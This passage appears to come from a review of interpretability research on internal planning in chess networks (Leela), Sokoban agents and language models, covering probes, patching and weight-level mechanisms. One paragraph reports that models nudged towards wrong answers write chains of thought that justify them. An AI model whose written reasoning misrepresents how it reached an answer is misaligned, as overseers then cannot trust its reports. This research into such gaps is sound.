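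A rating averages over thousands of positions, so it can hide the errors that would show how a player chooses its moves. Chess masters who studied the transformer's games for Ruoss and colleagues found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn move. So a policy can match a substantial search on average and still miss a reply that a very shallow search would find.

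Ruoss and colleagues describe their result as distilling an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm into a transformer, but their evidence shows only that the network approximates the algorithm's output. A network might estimate the chance of winning from features that usually accompany a win, such as an exposed enemy king, or by following a few critical lines of play. If both methods gave equally accurate estimates, the network would have the same rating with either one.

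Jones's measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities either. He had wondered whether strength would jump at some level of computation, which might have indicated that the networks had learned a key insight, but it rose smoothly. We'd expect a smooth rise if the networks gradually accumulated heuristics, but also if they learned to look ahead in one type of position after another.

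## Do chess networks look ahead in a single pass?

Since equal playing strength doesn't show how a network chooses its moves, several researchers have examined the networks' internals. Most have studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Its policy network can play without MCTS, so any look-ahead they find there must happen within a single forward pass.

Leela's design also makes it easier to study. The version in most of these experiments is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which learned from the visit counts of an earlier network's searches. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word. At each layer, the activity on a square is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much one square receives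 from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the activity on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network might store information about future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. They could therefore look for that information on specific squares.

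### What probes and interventions can prove

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. In the L/R problem with varying payments, an experimenter could train a probe to read from the activity at S whether the agent would later choose "up" or "down" at B. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have worked out the answer itself by comparing the payments for "up" and "down", which the activity probably includes, even if the network never compared them. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, to see how much it can work out without anything the network has learned.

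In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes the network's activity and measures the effect on its output. Ablation sets part of the activity to zero. Activation patching replaces part of it with activity from a run on a different input. In the L/R problem, the experimenter could run the network once with a payment of 6 for "up" and once with a payment of 0, then copy part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the network switches from R to L, its choice depended on information in that part. But the switch doesn't show whether that information was the future action at B or just the size of the payment. Changing information that matters can also have little effect on the output if the network keeps a copy of it elsewhere.

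The two methods therefore work best together, with a probe to identify what the activity represents and an intervention to test whether the network uses it.

### Future moves in difficult puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions where it would probably need to. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. Move 1 is the solver's move, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the solver's next move. They kept a puzzle only if a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the full network gave each of them at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

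In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that reduced the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but had little effect on the tiny network. Such changes should affect look-ahead much more than simple heuristics. The researchers then copied activity from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

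Jenner and colleagues measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of move 3 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of moves 1 and 3. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. In the puzzle with the knight, patching had the greatest effect at the altered square in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late layer. The important information thus seems to pass through the square of the future rook move before it reaches the square of the knight move.

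One attention head, L12H12, appears to account for much of this look-ahead. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of move 3 to the landing square of move 1. Setting this single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But removing the single weight had less effect in most puzzles, so the network must often rely on other heads or methods.

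The researchers also found 78 heads that mainly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after move 3. If a rook is due to land on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond move 3 and blocked the information leaving the square where the piece lands on that move, but only in the heads for that type of piece. They left open the connection to the square the piece would come from, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

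Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of move 3 from the network's activity, given the landing square of move 1. On puzzles it hadn't been trained on, the probe was right 92% of the time using the activity after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights, and a random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time.

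### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

The selection of puzzles limits how far these results generalise. Puzzles are unusual positions, and the experiments used only one in forty of them. The results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The probe's accuracy also depends on the selection, because nobody could predict move 3 reliably if it depended on an uncertain reply. The selection also favoured sacrifices. Moves 1 and 2 land on the same square in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the other 17% of chosen puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

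A more basic objection is that the network might recognise a pattern without representing any future move. It could follow a rule such as "a sacrifice in front of the king is good if a rook can give check on the line it opens". This rule would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would affect the network's choice. A probe might succeed because the trained network marks h4 as a good square for an attack. Comparison with a random network can't rule this out, because a random network hasn't learned to mark such squares.

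The experiment on piece types is harder to explain without look-ahead. The rook isn't on h4 yet, but the choice of move 1 depends on connections that represent how a rook would move from there, and much less on the connections for a bishop or knight. Using this information about a possible future state to choose a knight move is look-ahead, even if the network learned to do it only for certain kinds of attack.

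*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the mechanism depends on the kind of position. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head L12H12 was most important when moves 1 and 2 share a landing square and move 3 lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in other lines. A general planning procedure would be less likely to use different parts of the network for different patterns of squares.

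But Cruz also found that L12H12 often responded to the same pattern whether it occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, although some groups of puzzles were exceptions. Separate rules for particular sequences would probably not produce this result. Cruz concluded that he couldn't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap here, since the network could recognise a pattern in the current position and use it to bring a particular future move into the calculation.

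Even a much stronger network doesn't look ahead reliably. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyses a position in which BT4, a newer Leela network, could checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with its queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Removing White's g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%.

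To find out why, the researchers trained simpler replacements for the network's layers. These describe the network's activity with a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "own pawn on this square". Switching off the feature for the g2 pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%. They traced the mistake to features that represent threats and defences, and concluded that the network had overestimated its need to defend. Some of its calculation was sound. When they copied a feature that represents protection by an enemy rook onto h7, the probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%, as it should if h7 were protected. But a player who had looked one move ahead and seen checkmate would have no reason to care about the g2 pawn.

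### How far ahead?

Cruz extended the experiments to moves 5 and 7, the solver's third and fourth moves.

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the landing square of move 5 affected the network's choice of move 1. The effect was clearest when moves 1 and 2 share a landing square, moves 3 and 4 share another, and move 5 lands elsewhere. It was very small when moves 4 and 5 share one. To study move 7, Cruz collected about 2,200 longer puzzles under less strict conditions. Patching had a small effect, and in the group he examined most closely, a probe for move 7 did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Cruz considers move 7 close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence is much stronger for move 3 than for anything later.

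The results for the opponent's moves show why researchers need both probing and patching. Probes could read the landing squares of moves 2 and 4, but patching those squares had no strong effect when they differed from the solver's squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weak effect of move 2. The reply may be so obvious that the network doesn't need to store much about it. Or the intervention may hide the opponent's best reply from the network, in which case the network wouldn't rate move 1 any lower.

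It would be natural to expect longer look-ahead to use deeper layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, provides a partial test. He studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes an Elo rating as part of its input. The same network, with the same weights, can therefore play like a beginner or a strong player. Maia-3 has eight layers of 16 heads. Litman removed each head in turn, measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, and calculated the average depth of the effects:

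average depth = Σ (layer number × effect) / Σ effect

For example, if removing heads in layers 1, 4 and 6 changed the score by 2, 1 and 1, the average depth would be (2 + 4 + 6) / 4 = 3.

Raising the rating that Maia-3 imitates from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, the increase was 0.52 to 0.55 layers. The average depth also increased for quiet moves that threatened nothing, and for blunders, which the network became less likely to play. The increases may therefore not mean that Maia-3 looks further ahead when it imitates stronger players.

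Longer mates didn't produce larger shifts either. Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position and found extra shifts of 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the network stored later moves in deeper layers, the shift should grow with the length of the mate. So the results give no reason to use a calculation's depth in the network to measure how many moves ahead the network looks. They also don't show whether Maia-3 represents future moves at all, because Litman measured where heads affect a move's score, not what information they carry.

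### When the network finds the right move but plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that there is "no reason to expect" the network to represent the best line when it fails a puzzle. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested this assumption on the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and found many failed puzzles in which the network does represent the best line.

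A method called the logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes what remains to the part of the network that scores moves. In a tournament between the truncated networks and the full one, the rating was 609 after one layer, 1117 after twelve, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 for the full network.

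The preferred move often changed from layer to layer. In one mate in two, the network initially favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, and reached the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten", the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

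A middle layer might prefer the right move by luck, or because it favours checks and captures. To check, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of move 3 was again unusually important. Setting the special weight in L12H12 to zero again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one puzzle, it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles, but the network was clearly still looking ahead in many positions where it played the wrong move.

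The forgotten solutions had something in common. About 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a general preference for safe play. To check, they used measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each measure on average:

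average change = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the measure. Early and middle layers favoured attack. Later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then intervened near the end of the network, at layer 13, to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

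This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the intervention simply uncovered moves the network had already worked out. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making a network more aggressive should help it solve puzzles regardless of how it chooses its moves. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer, so there was no forgotten solution to recover in those cases.

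The network's training target does not explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles and ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimated chance of winning was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The queen sacrifice that Miłosz and colleagues described showed a similar mismatch. The likely explanation is that cautious play usually works well in the positions the network trained on. The final layer adds almost 600 Elo points in ordinary play, even though it discards many correct puzzle solutions.

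An observer therefore can't infer much from one move about how the network chose it. If the network misses a checkmate, it may still have represented the mating line but rejected it. If it finds the checkmate, it may have used a heuristic, since even the tiny network assigns a fair probability to the right moves in many puzzles. Knowing about the look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict the move either, because other parts of the network can outweigh it.

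### One line or several?

The experiments of Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares several. To investigate this, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each first move also had to lead to a predictable reply and a predictable move 3, and the solver's four moves had to land on different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these conditions, and some of the groups he analysed contained fewer than 50.

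Patching the activations at move 3's landing square in one of two lines of play often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information from move 3 to move 1 separately within each line. This suggests the network can look ahead along two lines in the same forward pass.

*Tracing the Thought* reports similar evidence for BT4. In each position, the researchers identified the 100 features that most affected the probability of each of the network's top two moves. On average, 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both, and this fell below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than features for the other move. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning.

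Some of this separation follows from the network's design. Leela scores each move using the activity on the move's start and end squares, so different moves would probably depend on different features even in a network that used only heuristics. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, anything that weakens one move also makes the others more likely. Cruz's result is more informative because the weakening came from the square of a future move. It suggests that the network scores at least two moves partly by what could follow each, and favours the one with the higher score.

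That is a comparison of short lines, which could be a very limited form of search. A tree search would also consider different replies by the opponent, and none of these studies found the network doing this. Cruz's puzzles couldn't have revealed it, because he selected positions where the reply to each first move was predictable. A better test would use positions where the opponent has two good replies that require different follow-ups, and check whether the network represents both before it chooses its move.

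## Do agents trained by trial and error learn to plan?

Leela's look-ahead may come partly from the search that produced its training targets. A network that learns only from rewards has no search to imitate, so any planning inside it must come from trial and error. Researchers have looked for such planning mainly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level becomes unsolvable.

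In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on levels with four boxes. It received a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. DRC is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step of the game to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square, and the network updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. The version in most of the studies, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each action, making nine successive layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick". DRC has no search program and no built-in model of the game.

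### Three behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged the network by its behaviour alone, testing for three abilities they would expect of any planner: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and making good use of extra time.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and three networks with some form of planning built into their design solved 84%, 57% and 56%. With seven boxes instead of four, the performance of DRC(3,3) dropped by only 3.5%, while that of a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick dropped by 18.5%.

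To test learning from limited data, the researchers trained the larger and smaller networks on 10,000 levels. The larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. If the networks had mainly memorised solutions, we would expect the larger one to show the bigger gap, because it has more room to store them.

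In the third test, the researchers let the network compute for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the board stayed the same. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

The first two results are evidence against stored answers, but good heuristics would also generalise to new levels. The third is harder to explain with heuristics, because a simple rule applied to an unchanged board should give the same answer each time. Still, the extra ticks might only help the network settle on a first move, without representing later ones.

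### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* supplied the missing internal evidence. The researchers trained their own DRC(3,3) and guessed that it would plan square by square, since what happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it. They looked for two facts about each square. One was whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction, and the other was whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

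The correct label for each square depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained probes to predict each square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes had only 160 weights, but they did far better than similar probes that read the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input helped a lot when it read the board but very little when it read the network's memory. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns, much as Leela does with future moves.

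Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a set of hard levels. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and gives few false alarms. The probe for box directions scored 86.4%, and the probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3%. The box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

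Drawing the probe's predictions as arrows on the board maps the routes the network has in memory. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, these routes grew over the first few ticks and steps of a level. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the first route took a box through a corridor to the nearest target. No wall was in the way, but the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have reached the far side to push it. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked. In other levels, it changed which box would go to which target, or found a new route after the researchers added a wall across the old one.

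These examples come from levels that the researchers built to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such revisions happen. But a broader measurement supports them. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the routes in its memory matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

### Changing the plan

The researchers edited these routes to test whether the network uses them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, in which the network normally chose the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

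A probe has a list of weights w for each label, and adding w to the numbers g stored for a square makes the network represent that label more strongly:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

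| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied widely from set to set, so the comparison is rough, but the probe weights worked better in every layer.

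The edit at the start of the long route covered just one square and stopped once the agent or the box had passed that square, so the agent had to find the rest of the route itself. In the examples that the researchers show, the arrows on later squares also changed to follow the long route. This suggests that the edit changed the agent's plan and didn't just dictate its next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect individual moves in their hard levels. Their edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures seem to have been pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rate was 82.5%. For the agent's own directions, it was only 20.7%. So most of the plan appears to concern the boxes, with the agent's walking fitted around them.

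*Interpreting Emergent Planning* also links the plan to the benefit of extra thinking time over the course of training. It compares 50 copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The copies that benefited reliably from extra thinking time were those in which probes could already read the routes well.

### Pacing to gain time

If waiting improves the plan, an agent might learn to wait on its own. The original DRC had no action for standing still, but Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box. This looked like a mistake because each step carried a penalty.

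They found 13,702 such loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. The agent's plan was usually poor when a loop started, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not looping. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 outside them. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

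They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did so instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that most of the loops serve to give the networks more time to compute, although some may be accidental.

The extra time mainly prevents hasty moves. Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block later boxes. The loops are some of the best behavioural evidence that the agent plans, though someone who saw only its movements would probably take them for aimless wandering.

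### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a route is in the network's memory, but not how it got there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process in the network's weights. Each of DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square, so the memory consists of 96 maps of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they called path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

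Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases.

A route starts when the network detects a box, a target or the agent and activates a few squares beside it. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the route. The network applies the same kernels at every square. In simplified form, if R(x) is the activation of a "box right" channel at column x, one kernel extends the route forward from a box and another extends it backward from a target:

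R(x + 1) ← w · R(x)

R(x − 1) ← w · R(x)

Here w is a positive weight. Other kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn to the route. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend the route straight ahead and to add a turn only when it can't. The route is complete when the part growing from a box meets the part growing from a target.

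Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops the route from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a route also carry this negative activation back along it, so a dead end weakens the steps that led there. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight at a junction where it could have turned. It then turned at a wall and hit another wall. The negative activation travelled back to the junction and weakened the straight branch until the other branch replaced it and led to a solution. When the researchers made the activation at the last wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

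They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Removing the negative value preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store moves more than about ten steps away. The rate was 48.9% for the channels that store nearer moves, probably because negative values in those channels also have other functions.

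One of these functions is to choose between competing routes. The channels for nearby moves in different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so a small advantage grows. Suppose, for illustration, that two directions start with activations of 0.52 and 0.48, and that each update multiplies an activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other one. After one update they are 0.54 and 0.46, after four they are 0.82 and 0.18, and after five the weaker one is below zero. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, and one route suppressed the other within about two steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

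The channels for more distant moves don't take part in this competition, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. After the first push, the plan for the second shifts to the channels for nearby moves.

The mechanism also explains a limit on how far the network can plan. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that could read only one board size, so that it could play on larger boards. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but no larger ones, however long it waited. The later paper traced such failures to activation that fades as a route gets longer. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation, for example, only about a fifth would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, although larger increases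 could make its plans chaotic. Because this repair was based on the explanation, its success is good evidence that the explanation is right.

### How this differs from textbook search

A textbook search program represents possible states, uses a model to predict which state follows each action, has a rule for choosing where to search next, and assigns values to the results. DRC has a rough counterpart to each of these. Its kernels encode where a box moves when pushed, which is part of a model of the game, and activation strength serves as a kind of value. But its plan is a set of routes across the current board, whereas a search program would usually generate a series of future boards. DRC also works on many squares at once instead of expanding one position at a time.

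The two methods also choose between routes differently. The agent loses reward with every step, so a program that compared total rewards would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. DRC usually takes the shorter route too, but apparently because a short route connects first and then suppresses its rivals. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. An observer who inferred from ordinary levels that the agent values short routes would predict its behaviour well but be wrong about how it chooses.

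Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the benefit from thinking time was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 paper, which has several of the same authors, found the competition between routes that the earlier study had missed. It describes the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

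The newer evidence is good enough to call DRC a planner, because it represents future actions, drops routes that would fail and chooses between alternatives before it acts. "Search" fits more loosely, because directions compete on individual squares and nobody has found the network predicting the total reward of a whole plan. The account of the weights is also incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes alters the plan in a way that doesn't match the best solution. Negative activation at walls would not by itself explain the blocked corridor either, since no wall blocked that route.

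Explicit search can still be more thorough. On the hardest levels that Guez and colleagues tested, a DRC with nine layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### What the result depends on

Repeated ticks are not essential. The nine-layer DRC runs its layers only once per action, yet on medium-difficulty levels it eventually did slightly better than DRC(3,3) (94% against 91.5%). *Interpreting Emergent Planning* also reports evidence of planning in a version without repeated ticks and in a feed-forward network, which has no memory between steps and so has to rebuild its plan at each one. Recurrence therefore seems to matter less for having a plan than for improving it over time.

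A grid-shaped memory appears to matter more. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary list of numbers but kept the three layers and three ticks, the success rate fell from 99% to 74%. DRC consists of standard parts, but their arrangement suits Sokoban unusually well, because a push moves a box by one square and a kernel carries activation by one square. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kind of extension kernels in four more DRC networks that they trained separately, so the method is not specific to one training run. They caution that other architectures might learn a different method.

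The variety of levels probably matters too. The main training set contained 900,000 levels, far too many for memorising a solution to each one to be practical. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels for the network to progress gradually to harder ones.

The role of irreversible mistakes is less clear. They make it worthwhile to think before acting, which would explain why DRC learned to pace. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning* also reports preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that played Mini PacMan, a maze game with no boxes to get stuck. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which the agent can also pull boxes, and so undo its mistakes.

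Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, a setting much less like a puzzle. The agents could see only a 9 × 11 window of a 96 × 96 arena. They had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food ran out where they ate it. They learned without a model of the world, and their memory was a list of 512 numbers that weren't arranged in a grid. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places where they had found food. They tended to choose places where they had eaten less and to avoid those where they had met more predators. Replacing the recurrent network with a feed-forward one made performance much worse.

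Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this behaviour planning-like. It clearly requires memory, but an agent could produce it by remembering a few locations and following a rule such as "return to the safest place with food left". The researchers also trained decoders to predict an agent's future position from its memory, to measure how far ahead it plans. Such a decoder can succeed without planning, because an agent that keeps walking in one direction has a predictable future position. In some experiments, the agents' spatial knowledge didn't come from rewards alone, because the researchers also trained them to report their own position. Without this extra training, they did worse in large arenas. The evidence for planning in ForageWorld is therefore much weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers can rewrite a route in the network's memory and watch the agent follow it.

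## Do language models plan before they write?

A language model writes one token at a time, with one forward pass for each, and it can plan either in the text it writes or within its forward passes. If asked to schedule a week of meetings, it may list the constraints and try out an arrangement in text before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model may also plan within its forward passes without writing the plan down. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the model's internal activity.

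Explicit plans are easy to read, but they may not show how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. The suggested answer seems to have shaped the reasoning, so the forward passes probably represented that answer before the model wrote it. Researchers therefore have to look inside a model to find out whether it plans, even when it writes out a plan.

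### Preparing for later words, or helping them by accident

Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token of existing text, so it isn't obvious why they would prepare for later ones. They might do so because each forward pass can read the activity from earlier positions. During training, an error at one position therefore also adjusts the computation at the positions before it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the whole training signal as a double sum:

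∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the prediction error at position j, and ∇ᵢ is its slope with respect to the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i encourage the model to compute at position i what only a later prediction needs, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching.

Information can also help later predictions by accident. A model continuing a recipe might represent that the text is about baking because this helps it choose the next word. The same information makes "oven" easier to predict twenty words later, even though the model didn't compute it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues call such information breadcrumbs. A probe could predict "oven" from the model's activity whether or not the model had computed the information to help predict that word.

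To separate the two explanations, they trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. If these did much worse than ordinary models, pre-caching must matter. The first test was an artificial task that rewarded preparation. At each step n, a small transformer received a random number xₙ. It usually had to output xₙ, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The best time to compute sin(10xₙ) was at step n, even though the output at that step didn't depend on it. The ordinary model did this even when p was 0.01, so that each value had a 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always output zero.

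On ordinary text, by contrast, a language model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters had a prediction loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models rely mainly on breadcrumbs. But in a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

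These models are tiny by current standards, and an average over all tokens could hide a lot of planning. A rhyme constrains only one word per line, so a model could plan every rhyme in a poem and still barely lower its average loss.

Later work on general text also favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained simple maps on the activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that helped predict the next token. Being able to predict a model's next few words from its activity is therefore poor evidence that the model plans them.

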